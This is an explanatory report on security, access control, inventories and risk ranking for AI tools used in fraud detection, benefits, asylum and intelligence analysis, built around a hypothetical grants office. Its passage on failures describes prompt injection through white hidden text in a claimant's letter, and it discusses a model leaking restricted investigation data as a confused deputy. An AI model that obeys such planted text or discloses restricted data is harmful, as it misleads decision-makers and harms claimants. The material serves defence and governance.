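# Security, access control and human review for AI tools in sensitive analysis, and the gap for models built in-house

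## How AI enters sensitive analysis and what can go wrong

Sensitive analysis turns records about people, organisations or events into a judgement that someone in authority acts on. For example, a bank may refuse a loan, a benefits office may stop a payment, or a minister may take a position after reading a briefing. Organisations now use AI for a good deal of this work. Each use relies on a model, which is a method for turning input data into an estimate, a score, a classification or a piece of text. A model can be a formula with three variables or a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to text. Staff usually use a model as part of an AI tool, which also includes the software, data connections and permissions through which they use it. The person making the decision receives an analytical product, which may be a report, a score, a summary or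 a briefing.

Many of the safeguards predate the technology. Banks were testing their credit and risk models long before language models existed. American intelligence agencies have written standards for describing sources and separating facts from judgements. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces these standards to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The newer difficulty is that AI can now be used at every step between the raw data and the decision, often where the person deciding cannot see it.

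### From raw data to a decision

Suppose a public grants office has 400 staff and handles 50,000 claims a year, of which about 500 are fraudulent. The office's own analysts have built a scoring model that flags suspicious claims. A language model bought from a vendor then drafts a summary of each flagged claim. The analysts connected the language model to three document stores: the claim files, the office's correspondence with claimants, and an investigations store with material on suspected fraud, which only 20 staff have clearance to open. A caseworker reads the summary and decides whether to suspend payment. If the caseworker gets it wrong, the office either pays a fraudster or withholds money from an honest claimant.

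AI enters this chain when the office uses it to select and score cases, search for and summarise documents, and draft the text that the caseworker reads. Each of these uses exists somewhere in government. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, lists text summarisation, document processing and predictive modelling among the common uses that American federal agencies reported for 2025.

Selection matters most, because nobody looks at the cases the model passes over. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a simple profile to pick out students who might be receiving grants they were not due. The profile gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). DUO then narrowed the files to a shortlist of 1,000 and sent inspectors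 to those students' homes. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the inspectors might open wardrobes and count toothbrushes to check whether the student lived there.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, a state benefit, before it pays them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Selection can also help the person selected. The model in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* picks out messages whose wording suggests that a claimant may be at risk of harm, so that staff can answer them sooner.

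The best-documented use of AI for searching and summarising is at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which piloted two tools with asylum decision-makers between May and December 2024. One finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in a claimant's home country. It uses retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a store and gives them to a language model to answer from. The other summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the search tool saved decision-makers an average of 37 minutes per case and the summary tool 23 minutes. Both tools are now in use, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing led by a digital-rights campaign group. A government answer reproduced without a date on Parallel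 Parliament's *Asylum* page describes the summary tool's operational roll-out as still to come, presumably because the answer is older.

Drafting goes further than summarising because the tool also proposes what the facts mean. In McMahon's surveillance example, a report records that a man drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A language model might condense this to "drove evasively", which is an inference about the man's purpose. An analyst who reads only the condensed version cannot tell that the observers never reported evasion. In the grants office, a summary might similarly turn two changes of bank account into "attempted to conceal payments".

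The caseworker at the end of the chain sees one page. It does not show which claims the scoring model passed over, which documents the search missed, or which sentence is the language model's own inference. McMahon points out that intelligence analysts may not know that an AI tool helped produce the findings they build on, so asking them to declare their use of AI would reveal only some of that use.

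### Four failures and the safeguards against them

Things can go wrong at any of these steps, and there are four kinds of failure: someone believes a wrong output, data reaches an unauthorised person inside the organisation, data leaves the organisation, or an outsider manipulates the output. These failures have different causes, and a safeguard that works well against one may do nothing against another.

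The first risk is that the tool makes an error and a person accepts it. For example, a caseworker suspends a claimant's payment because an AI summary lists two missed deadlines when the claimant missed none. Testing the tool before anyone relies on it shows how often it makes such errors. Human review, in which a person checks a particular output before anyone relies on it, is meant to keep people from accepting them. In the Home Office pilot, technical specialists read every interview summary before releasing it and withdrew 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The designers kept the pilot simple by leaving out references to the transcript, and 23% of users were not fully confident in what they read. Without references, a reader can check a summary only by rereading the transcript, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. In Britain, an unchecked error ended up in West Midlands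 Police's argument for banning visiting football fans, which cited a match that an AI assistant had made up.

The Home Office also found that the tools did not appear to affect the quality of decisions. But the decision-makers saw only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, which removed the worst ones. The pilot therefore does not show how the summary tool would affect decisions if an office dropped that check to save money.

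A correct output can also do harm if people use it for the wrong purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three American bank regulators issued in April 2026, says of models in general that even a sound and accurate one carries high risk when someone misapplies it. If the grants office's analysts designed the score to rank claims for checking, a caseworker who cites a high score as proof of fraud is misusing it, even if the score is accurate.

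Data can reach the wrong person inside the organisation without any error or attack. The grants office's language model can read the investigations store, which most caseworkers cannot. If the tool includes whatever is relevant in its summary, a caseworker without clearance learns that the claimant's brother is under investigation. Testing for accuracy would not catch this, since the whole summary may be true. The remedy is access control, in particular the rule of least privilege, under which each person and each program gets only the access its task needs. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, drew on a panel of 12 experts who named this kind of widened access among ten privacy risks of AI. They also warned that AI can infer sensitive facts that no single record contains, by combining records that look harmless separately. That is harder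 to control, because permissions apply to documents and no document contains the inference. The list covers what experts think could happen and includes no count of incidents, so it is little guide to how common these problems are.

Data may leave the organisation through someone who has every right to read it. For example, one of the 20 cleared staff might paste an investigation file into a public chatbot to get a quick summary. Or the office might buy a language model that runs on the vendor's computers, so that each request for a summary sends the vendor a claim file, under a contract that is vague about how long the vendor keeps it. Internal permissions do not address either case. The office can address both through isolation, which means running the tool in an environment with no outside connections, or only those it has chosen and can monitor.

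The fourth failure is deliberate manipulation by an adversary. In prompt injection, a language model wrongly follows text hidden in a document or message as an instruction. For example, a claimant attaches a letter containing an instruction, in white type on a white page, to describe the claim as fully verified. The model reads the instruction with the rest of the letter and may follow it. Risk scores can be manipulated more simply. A Dutch student who knew that living close to home raised the score could, in principle, have registered at an address further away. Ordinary testing tends to miss such attacks because ordinary test documents do not contain them, so testers have to write hostile ones. Isolation limits the damage by restricting what the tool can reach or do after an attack succeeds. Human review offers limited protection against hidden text, because a caseworker who opens the original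 letter will not see the white type.

Records don't prevent any of the four problems, but they matter in dealing with each one. When the office discovers the planted instruction in March, it needs to know which summaries drew on that letter, which version of the model wrote them, who read them and which payments stopped as a result. The record of which sources, model version and people produced a statement is called its provenance. Without it, the office cannot find the people it owes money to.

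### Bought, adapted and built

Who tests a tool, and who can, depends partly on where it came from. An organisation may buy a finished product and use it as delivered. It may buy a model and adapt it by training it further on the organisation's data, changing its settings, or connecting it to the organisation's documents. Or it may build the model itself, as DWP did with its urgent-message model, for which the department records no external supplier. From here on, "in-house model" means one that an organisation builds or substantially adapts for its own use.

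Bought and in-house models pose different problems for review. The Federal Reserve notes that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods that a bank would have if it had built the model itself. It still expects the bank to validate the model, which means checking, before and during use, that it works for its stated purpose and that its limits are known. The Federal Reserve also considers it sound practice to document, justify and evaluate any changes the bank makes to a vendor's model. An organisation can read all the code of a model it builds in-house, but the people who understand the model best are those who wrote it.

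An organisation that wants a tool based on a language model almost always has to buy the model and build the rest itself, because few organisations can afford to train a large language model and no vendor knows a particular office's files, rules and permissions. The asylum summary tool is an example. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the Home Office developed it on a model based on GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI.

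There is little good data on how common the mixture is. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined more than 3,600 AI uses that American federal agencies reported for 2025. Most entries lacked details of how the tool was developed. Among the roughly 1,600 that included them, contractors had a part in about 63%, alone or with agency staff. Among tools in full deployment, the share was 72%, and the remaining 28% were developed purely in-house. These figures combine contractors' solo work with joint work, so they cannot show how many tools are mixed. A contractor's custom-built model also differs from an off-the-shelf product.

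The grants office's scoring model was clearly built in-house. Its language model was bought, and the vendor has presumably tested it. But the office's analysts decided to let one tool read all three document stores on behalf of staff with different clearances, and the vendor never saw those stores. A manager who asks whether the product passed the vendor's tests will truthfully be told yes, but those tests do not cover the part of the tool most likely to leak.

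### Two kinds of review

Organisations that use AI in decisions about people often say that a human checks everything. In the fairness assessment of its advances model, DWP says the ultimate safeguard is that a person always intervenes and decides, with an employee looking at each request the model marks as high risk. This kind of human review checks individual outputs, whereas in an independent review, competent people who did not build the model examine the model itself and have the standing to stop or change it. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and asks for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the organisation to bring about changes. Its guidance does not cover language models, but none of these three conditions depends on the type of model.

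DUO had human review at two points, when staff chose files from the list and when inspectors visited students' homes. Neither stopped the profile from sending a disproportionate share of students with a non-European migration background into the checks. Holstege and colleagues report that this went unnoticed for over ten years, during which more than 350,000 students received a risk score, and that the government apologised in 2024 and set aside EUR 61 million for compensation. The problem may not have gone entirely unnoticed, however. An official report cited in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* found that people knew as early as 2010 that DUO's employees were mainly selecting vocational students with names that did not sound Dutch, but that nobody examined the profile in response. The staff's selection was itself biased, and no one was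 responsible for reviewing the process as a whole.

More diligent staff would not have solved this. A caseworker sees one file at a time, and only files that the model has already picked. Whether the model flags one group too often is a fact about thousands of files, including the ones it left alone. DWP's own figures bear this out. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports the department's finding that claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred by the advances model, although those referrals were less likely to prove correct when staff looked at them. No employee could have learned that from a single request. It appeared once someone added up the staff's decisions and compared them across age groups. (The yardstick is imperfect, as the staff who judged each request presumably knew that the model had flagged it.)

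Independent review cannot replace the caseworker's review either. Independent reviewers might find that the grants office's language model gets 9% of summaries wrong, but they cannot tell whether the summary the caseworker is reading is one of them. American federal rules therefore require both kinds of review for high-impact AI, which broadly means uses where AI output is the main basis for decisions about rights or safety.

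The grants office has only one of these safeguards, human review. A caseworker reads every summary before suspending a payment, so the office can truthfully say that a person makes each decision. But the analysts who built the scoring model also connected the language model to the data stores, and nobody else has examined the scoring model or the connection.

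## Listing the tools in use and ranking them by consequence

Nobody can review a tool they don't know exists. The grants office's manager knows about the language model, because the office pays a vendor for it, but may not know that the analysts let it read the investigations store. The office therefore needs an inventory of every AI tool in use, with enough detail to judge what would happen if each one went wrong. It then ranks the tools by how serious those consequences would be, because it cannot test and review them all with equal care.

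### What an entry holds

Listing uses works better than listing products. If caseworkers use one language model both to tidy their emails and to summarise claims, those uses need separate entries, since a mistake in a summary may stop someone's income, which is more serious than an embarrassing email. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget asks American federal agencies to list each "use case", including those where the AI is a feature inside other software.

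For the grants office's two tools, the core of the inventory might look like this:

| What the entry records | Scoring model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Manager responsible for fraud checks | Manager responsible for caseworkers |
| Purpose | Rank claims for checking | Summarise flagged claims |
| Data it reads | Claim records | Claim files, correspondence, investigations store |
| Model version | Office's version number and date of last change | Vendor's version number, and date the office last changed settings or connections |
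| Decision it feeds | Which of 50,000 claims a caseworker examines | Whether to suspend payment on a flagged claim |
| Who built it | The office's analysts | The vendor built the model; the office's analysts connected it to the stores |

The owner is the person responsible for how staff use the tool, who is usually not the person who wrote it. For the language model, the last row needs to include both the vendor and the connection that the analysts made, because listing only "vendor" would hide the analysts' part.

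*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes what the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, found when it examined selected banks in mid-2024. The banks' inventories generally also covered approvals, waivers (recorded permissions to skip a required safeguard), the use of personal data, and the systems that feed each model or depend on it. The inventories also helped banks keep each model to its approved use. For example, approval in one country did not automatically extend to another, where the data might differ. A few banks still kept their inventories in spreadsheets, which go out of date more easily. An office with 400 staff could probably manage with a spreadsheet if somebody has the job of updating it.

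American agencies must also state which demographic variables a model explicitly uses. This requirement would have revealed that DUO's profile used age, but not how the profile affected students with a migration background.

### Finding the tools that nobody registered

The grants office could begin with its sign-in records. If staff log in to outside services with their office accounts, the sign-in system keeps a list of those services, often with the permissions each one received, such as permission to read a mailbox. It also lists service accounts, which programs use to sign in to other systems. Someone should ask which program uses each account that can open the investigations store, and why. The answers alone could reveal what the analysts had connected to the language model.

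Spending records, including staff expense claims, show subscriptions that a team bought without telling anyone. They don't show free tools or AI features that a vendor adds to software the office already owns. Network records fill part of that gap by showing which outside addresses the office's computers contact. The IT team can compare those addresses with a list of known AI services. Neither kind of record shows when a caseworker uses a chatbot on a personal phone.

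The remaining option is to ask staff. Specific questions such as "What did you use to write this summary?" or "Do you use a score or a list to decide which files to open first?" work better than "Do you use AI?", because staff disagree about what counts as AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore found considerable ambiguity even among banks that used widely accepted definitions. Staff will answer more freely if the office promises not to punish them for anything they declare. In the Singapore banks, the team in charge of model risk often set up formal declarations and made the final decision on whether something was AI. Some banks also built online portals for identifying and classifying AI.

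These methods work better for bought tools than for in-house models. A scoring model that an analyst wrote and runs on the office's own server produces no invoice and no traffic to an outside service, and its author may think of it as a spreadsheet. The office therefore also needs to work backwards from each decision that affects a claimant, asking what the caseworker had in front of them and tracing each item back to the raw data. This is slower than searching records, but it finds models that don't appear in them.

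Doubtful cases should go on the list. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to lean towards inclusion, and to list tools that are still in development or on trial. It exempts research, but not where AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, so analysts can't keep a live scoring model off the list by calling it an experiment.

### Ranking by exposure and purpose

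The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, sets out one way to rank models. It is advice for large banks, but its reasoning also applies to other organisations.

The bank first considers a model's exposure, which is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions. It can often measure this, for instance by the value of the loans the model affects. It then judges the model's purpose, giving more weight to models that help it meet a legal requirement or control its financial risks. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality, or how much depends on the model's output, and either can be enough to make a model highly material.

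The bank then considers inherent risk, which comes from the model itself. This risk is higher when the model is complex, relies on many or important assumptions, or has poor inputs or gaps in its data. The regulators ask the bank to consider inherent risk and materiality in the context of each other, but give no formula for combining them. A very complicated model that forecasts how much paper the office will need has high inherent risk but almost no materiality, so it deserves little of a reviewer's time.

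### Ranking by effect on people

American agencies use a different test, from the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21. A use of AI is "high-impact" if the output is "a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, and if that decision or action has a legal or binding effect, or a material or otherwise significant one, on any of the following:

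- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

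To save agencies from arguing each case from scratch, the memorandum adds fifteen categories in which it presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses it as a principal basis for a decision or action. Grouped by subject, they are:

- safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services, robots and vehicles that could injure people, attack or active defence, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the design or testing of equipment and public works
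- medical devices, diagnosis and treatment, and decisions about public or private health insurance
- access to government buildings, sanctions and export controls, law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects or forecasting crime, and picking people out by face or other biometrics in public places
- limits on protected speech, and risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry, including asylum seekers
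- applications for government services and benefits, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties
- federal hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
- translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision

An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The usual reason would be that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. Human oversight is not a sufficient reason by itself, because the Office of Management and Budget says a use can be high-impact with or without it.

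An agency must follow seven minimum practices for any high-impact use. It must test the tool before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the tool in use, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment covers the tool's purpose, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and rights, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who had no part in development must comment on the assessment, and whoever accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the tool. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also grant waivers.

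### Singapore's third factor

The Singapore banks mostly ranked AI by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. The first two resemble materiality and inherent risk. Reliance is different because it takes account of how much autonomy the AI has and whether people check its output, so a human check can lower the rank. This conflicts with the American memorandum, whose approach is better. An organisation ranks its tools to decide how carefully to check them. If it lowers a tool's rank because a caseworker reads the output, it has assumed, before checking, that the caseworker catches the errors.

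The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) turned the three factors into draft guidelines for all financial institutions. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, the regulator asked firms to assess both inherent and residual materiality, roughly the risk before and after controls. If the inventory records both, a reader can see how much of a low rating depends on the human check.

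The authority issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all forms of AI, including language models and agents, which are language models that can take actions through other software. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) gives October 2027 and October 2028 as the dates for the two phases. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that the first phase covers inventories and risk assessments, and the second covers rigorous testing and monitoring. Under the final guidelines, a basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information, is enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm to the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. Examples include using AI to proofread emails or summarise internal meeting notes. Credit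 and insurance decisions need much stricter controls.

### The grants office's two tools

The scoring model ranks near the top under the bank regulators' method. Its exposure is very high because it scores all 50,000 claims, and its purpose is to limit losses from fraud. Its inherent risk may be considerable even if the formula is simple, because only about 1% of claims are fraudulent and the analysts had few examples to learn from. The language model gets no rank because the guidance does not cover it. The Federal Reserve excludes such models because they are new and changing quickly, but it still expects a bank's wider risk management to set controls for them. If the office applied the method to the language model anyway, it would find a similar purpose and more inherent risk than for the scoring model, but less exposure, because the language model receives only flagged claims.

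Both tools fall into the M-25-21 category that covers benefits and fraud detection, so the question is whether each output is a principal basis for a decision. The case is strong for the language model, because the caseworker suspends a payment after reading one page that it wrote. I think the score should also qualify, since a claim that the scoring model passes over never reaches the caseworker, and the definition requires only "a" principal basis, which leaves room for two. An official could still argue that the score merely opens a file, so the language model is the clearer case under the memorandum. This nearly reverses the ranking under the bank guidance, which puts the scoring model at the top and leaves out the language model.

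The language model could also be overlooked because the Office of Management and Budget lets agencies report common uses collectively, including summarising long reports, drafting documents and searching an agency's own information. High-impact uses still need their own entries, but an official who sees "summarising" on the list of common uses might not ask what the summaries are for.

The two methods also differ over whose loss counts. The bank regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. When the grants office wrongly suspends an honest claim, it loses almost nothing at first and may even record a saving, while the claimant may be unable to pay the rent. A model that decided a few dozen emergency payments a year would have very little exposure but could still be high-impact. A public office should therefore apply the memorandum's test first. Because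 that test gives only a yes or a no, the office can then use exposure and inherent risk to decide which high-impact tools to examine first.

### How rankings go wrong

Simple tools can do serious harm, as DUO's profile did for years. Ranking tools by technology is a common mistake that misses this, because anything with a language model in it goes to a committee while a short formula goes unreviewed. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian financial firms, asked the Singapore regulator to anchor oversight in "context, use, and impact". It is right about this, although its members would like fewer rules.

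The American schemes partly make the same mistake. SR 26-2 leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. M-25-21 treats no system as too simple to count as AI, but it excludes systems that work entirely by rules people have defined. If the grants office's analysts had written a list of fraud points by hand, with three points for a new bank account and two for a recent move, it would probably fall outside both. The office should list and rank it anyway, because a stopped payment would affect the claimant in the same way.

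A correct ranking can also become wrong within a year. Suppose that caseworkers at first read every claim file in full and used the summary only to navigate it, but stopped opening the files as they came to trust the summaries. The summary would then be the main basis for suspending payments, although the software is the same. The Federal Reserve expects banks to monitor models they consider immaterial for conditions that would make them material. M-25-21 counts a significant change in a tool's context, scope or purpose as a significant modification, even if the code is unchanged. Each entry therefore needs a date for the next rating and a few events that bring it forward, such as a new group of users, a new data store or a new decision that relies on the output. Someone also has to ask caseworkers how they use the tool now, because no system log will show that they have stopped reading the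 files.

The hardest problem to see in a ranked list is a flaw that several tools share. Suppose the post room stamps letters with the date it opens them rather than the date they arrive, so 2% of claims wrongly show a missed deadline. That is 1,000 claims a year, twice the number of fraudulent ones. The scoring model raises the score for a missed deadline, the language model mentions it in the summary, and a small model that schedules reminder letters marks the claimant as unreliable. The caseworker sees what look like three separate signs of trouble, but all three come from the same dating error. Rating the tools one at a time would not reveal this, and the reminder model would probably rank too low for anyone to examine it.

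The Federal Reserve therefore advises banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, looking for shared data, assumptions and methods. A few of the banks in the Monetary Authority of Singapore's review used their inventories for this. The grants office can start by sorting its own inventory by data source instead of by rank. If many tools depend on the same field, the office should check that field as carefully as it would check its highest-ranked model, even if each tool is minor.

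## Controlling who and what can reach the data

The grants office's manager learns from the inventory that the language model can read all three document stores. The manager has to decide who may read those stores through the model. The office already has rules about which of its 400 staff may open which files, but it wrote them for people who open the files themselves.

### Access by role and access by attribute

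The simplest rules grant access by role. The office defines roles such as "caseworker" and "investigator", decides which files each role may open, and gives every employee one or more roles. Caseworkers get the claim files and the correspondence, and the 20 cleared staff also get the investigations store. Anyone can see from the list who has access to what. But because the role gives every caseworker the same access, a caseworker can open all 50,000 of the year's claims, including a neighbour's. To prevent this with roles alone, the office would need a separate role for almost every caseworker.

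Access by attribute checks each request for a file against a rule about the person, the file and the circumstances. For example, an employee may open an investigation file if they hold a clearance, are assigned to that case and are using an office computer. When the case passes to a colleague, the access passes too, without anyone editing a list. American intelligence agencies have had guidance on this method since 2010, according to *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' list of the agencies' published rules.

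Attribute-based rules, however, depend entirely on accurate labels. If someone forgets to mark a file as an investigation, a rule about investigations won't protect it. They also make it harder to say in advance who can open a given file. The grants office could reasonably use roles to decide who enters each store and attributes to decide which files they can open inside the investigations store.

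Both methods depend on the store identifying the person who makes the request. When a language model sits between the person and the files, the request usually comes from the tool's service account. The store checks that account's rights and returns the file without identifying the employee who will read the result. Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because it has more authority than the person it is working for and mistakenly uses that authority on their behalf. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a caseworker asks an ordinary question about a claim.

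The office cannot fix this by instructing the language model to keep investigations secret, because the instruction is only more input text, which the model will follow most of the time but not always. A permission check is ordinary software that looks up the person and the file and returns the same result every time.

### Three places to check permission

Retrieval has several steps, and the office can check permission at more than one of them:

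1. Indexing software copies the documents from the stores and cuts them into passages of a few paragraphs each.
2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers, and saves the passages and numbers in an index.
3. When a caseworker asks about a claim, the software converts the question in the same way and searches the index for the closest passages.
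4. It takes the best matches, perhaps ten, and sends them to the language model together with the question.
5. The language model writes an answer from what it received.

Permissions are easy to lose at the first step, when files are copied into the index. The investigations store controls who can open the original file, but the indexed copy has no such protection unless the software also copies the permissions.

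If it does, the office can check permission before the search. The software works out which passages this caseworker may read and searches only those. Nothing from the investigations store can then affect the answer, and the caseworker could have opened all ten passages anyway. The weakness is that the permissions in the index can be out of date. If the index updates them every Sunday and an investigator loses their clearance on Monday, the tool will keep giving them investigation files for six days.

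The office can instead search everything and check the retrieved passages before passing them to the language model. The software can check the permissions in the original store to see whether this person may open each file today, which solves the problem of stale permissions. But if six of the ten closest passages come from the investigations store, the software removes them and the model has to write its summary from the other four, even though the index held more useful passages from the claim file. A message saying "six results hidden" can also reveal to the caseworker that an investigation exists. The best arrangement is to filter before the search and then check the few retrieved passages against the live permissions.

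Checking only the finished answer is a much weaker control, because the language model has already read the restricted text. Permissions are attached to files, and the answer is new text with no permissions attached. A filter would have to recognise restricted information however it is worded. It might catch "under investigation for fraud" and miss "colleagues are looking into the family's other claims". It would have even more trouble with an answer that repeats nothing from the investigation but recommends unusually close checks because of it. A filter that is itself a language model will also make mistakes. Even when the filter blocks the answer, the restricted passages may remain in the tool's logs.

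A filter on answers is still useful as a backstop, for instance to catch a bank account number in a mislabelled file, but the office shouldn't rely on it to keep data from staff who lack the clearance to see it.

### One account or each user's own rights

The grants office's analysts connected the language model to the stores through a single service account that can read all three. The 380 staff without clearance can therefore get information from the investigations store by asking the assistant. The analysts needed an account that worked for every user, and it was easiest to give it the rights of the most privileged users, so the staff gained this access without anyone deciding to grant it.

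If the assistant acts with each user's own access rights, the 20 cleared staff can still reach the investigations store through it, but the 380 caseworkers cannot. The office loses very little, because it never meant caseworkers to read those files.

When the tool writes summaries overnight, before any caseworker has asked for one, there is no user whose access rights it can use. The overnight job should therefore run under an account that can read only the claim files and the correspondence, which the eventual reader may see. If one of the 20 asks for a fuller summary that includes the investigation, the tool should save it in the investigations store, because every caseworker could read it in the claim file.

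Letting the assistant search with each person's own access rights also exposes old mistakes in those rights. For example, an investigator may have left a spreadsheet of suspects in a folder that all staff can open, and nobody found it for years because nobody knew to look. The assistant will find it the first time someone asks a question that resembles its contents, and every permission check will pass. Before connecting a data store, the office should search it for files that are open to far more people than need them.

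### Facts that are harmless until combined

Even with perfect file permissions, people can infer restricted information from records they are allowed to read. Suppose a caseworker may read a claim file, the related correspondence and a shared calendar. The file shows that a payment stopped on 3 March, the correspondence shows that the office asked for original bank statements that week, and the calendar shows a meeting between the caseworker's manager and an investigator. Together, the records strongly suggest that the claimant is under investigation.

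An assistant can join the three facts in a few seconds for someone who only asked why the payment was late. Without it, a caseworker could have made the same connection, but would have needed an afternoon and a reason to suspect something.

Labelling every sensitive combination in advance is impractical. With *n* sources, there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 ways to combine two or more of them. A manager could review the four combinations of the office's three document stores one by one, but 20 sources have 1,048,555 combinations. Whether a combination is sensitive also usually depends on the particular records involved, and there are far more records than stores.

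In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and how to tell whether the user may see the combined answer. There is no standard answer yet, even from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards body, which published the paper. Federal agencies have little other guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Office of Management and Budget's AI guidance does not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. The GAO's experts also warned that removing data to protect privacy can make a tool perform worse.

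The office can reduce the number of combinations by withholding data that a tool doesn't need, such as the staff calendar from a tool that summarises claims. It can also restrict each request to one claimant's records, so a caseworker can't get a list of everyone whose payments stopped after a meeting with investigators. It can write explicit rules for the few combinations it knows are sensitive. Those rules won't cover combinations nobody has thought of, so staff also need a way to report answers that reveal more than they should.

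### Models trained on restricted data

Retrieval leaves restricted files in a store, where software can check permission each time a file is requested. If an organisation instead trains a language model on its documents, training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and the model may later reproduce names, phrases or whole passages from those documents. Software can't apply file permissions to this material because the model doesn't hold it as separate files. The organisation also can't easily remove one document afterwards, short of training the model again without it.

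The grants office should decide who can use a model based on what the model could reveal about its training data. If the office trained its language model on the investigations store to make it write like an investigator, any user might be able to extract a suspect's name. Only the 20 cleared staff should then use that model, even for questions unrelated to investigations. A scoring formula with three weights, fitted to hundreds of fraud cases from the same store, can be much safer because it may contain nothing that identifies any one case.

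Intelligence Community Directive 505 bases its classification rule on that question. Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, signed the directive on 17 January 2025. A later technical amendment took account of orders President Trump issued three days after the signing, and the amended text contains the rule. The rule applies to agencies that mark their information by level of secrecy and add control markings to limit who may receive it.

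Each agency's chief AI officer first judges whether a model could plausibly disclose or reconstruct the classified data it was "exposed" to. If it could, its output takes the highest classification and most restrictive control markings of all that data, though staff may apply a different marking where established classification guidance warrants one. If it could not, staff mark its output as they would comparable work done without AI. The model must also run on computers approved for the data it handles, the data it could reveal and whatever its own capabilities would disclose. Agencies must also consider classification by compilation, where facts become classified when combined.

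The highest-marking rule will cause over-classification. Suppose an agency trains a language model on top-secret reports and then uses it to translate a newspaper article. Unless guidance allows a lower marking, the translation must be marked top secret. A similar problem would arise if the grants office trained a language model on all three stores. Even if only one summary in a hundred contained anything from an investigation, every summary would carry the investigations marking, and the 380 staff without clearance could read none of them.

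Some over-classification is reasonable because a reader usually cannot tell whether a detail in the output came from a secret file or from the question. An agency can later lower a marking that was too high, but it cannot take back a secret it has released. Over-classification can also do harm. Analysts may miss a warning because they lack the clearance for a harmless summary, and people who see too many absurd markings may stop taking them seriously. The directive creates pressure both to over-classify and to share, since it also tells agencies to follow an existing "responsibility to provide" intelligence to colleagues who need it.

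The exception applies only if someone has already written guidance that covers the output. Even then, the person applying the guidance may have to judge whether the text contains a secret, a judgement the highest-marking rule was meant to avoid.

The directive also doesn't define "exposed", and a good deal depends on its meaning. An ordinary language model does not change when it reads a retrieved document. If the tool keeps no memory between sessions, the model cannot recreate documents from earlier sessions, so it is sensible to count only the current session's documents. On a stricter reading, one top-secret document would raise the marking of everything the model wrote afterwards. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to keep secrets out of training data, use retrieval instead, and run separate copies of a model for different levels of secrecy. The rule works well as a default if it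 leads designers to make these choices, but it works badly as the permanent marking for a model that everyone uses.

### Whether the directive still applies

Directive 505 cites National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, for its goals. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" but did not name Directive 505.

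The classification rule probably survives. The directive rests on the National Security Act, an intelligence authorisation law and Executive Order 12333, none of which NSPM-11 rescinded. The parts about impact assessments and minimum risk practices are less likely to survive, because they direct agencies to follow NSM-25 and its companion framework. It would be odd to abolish an order resting on separate law through the words "associated guidance", although they could arguably cover the whole directive. NSPM-11 also directs the heads of intelligence agencies to update their policies once new guidance is out, which suggests that existing policies were meant to remain until then.

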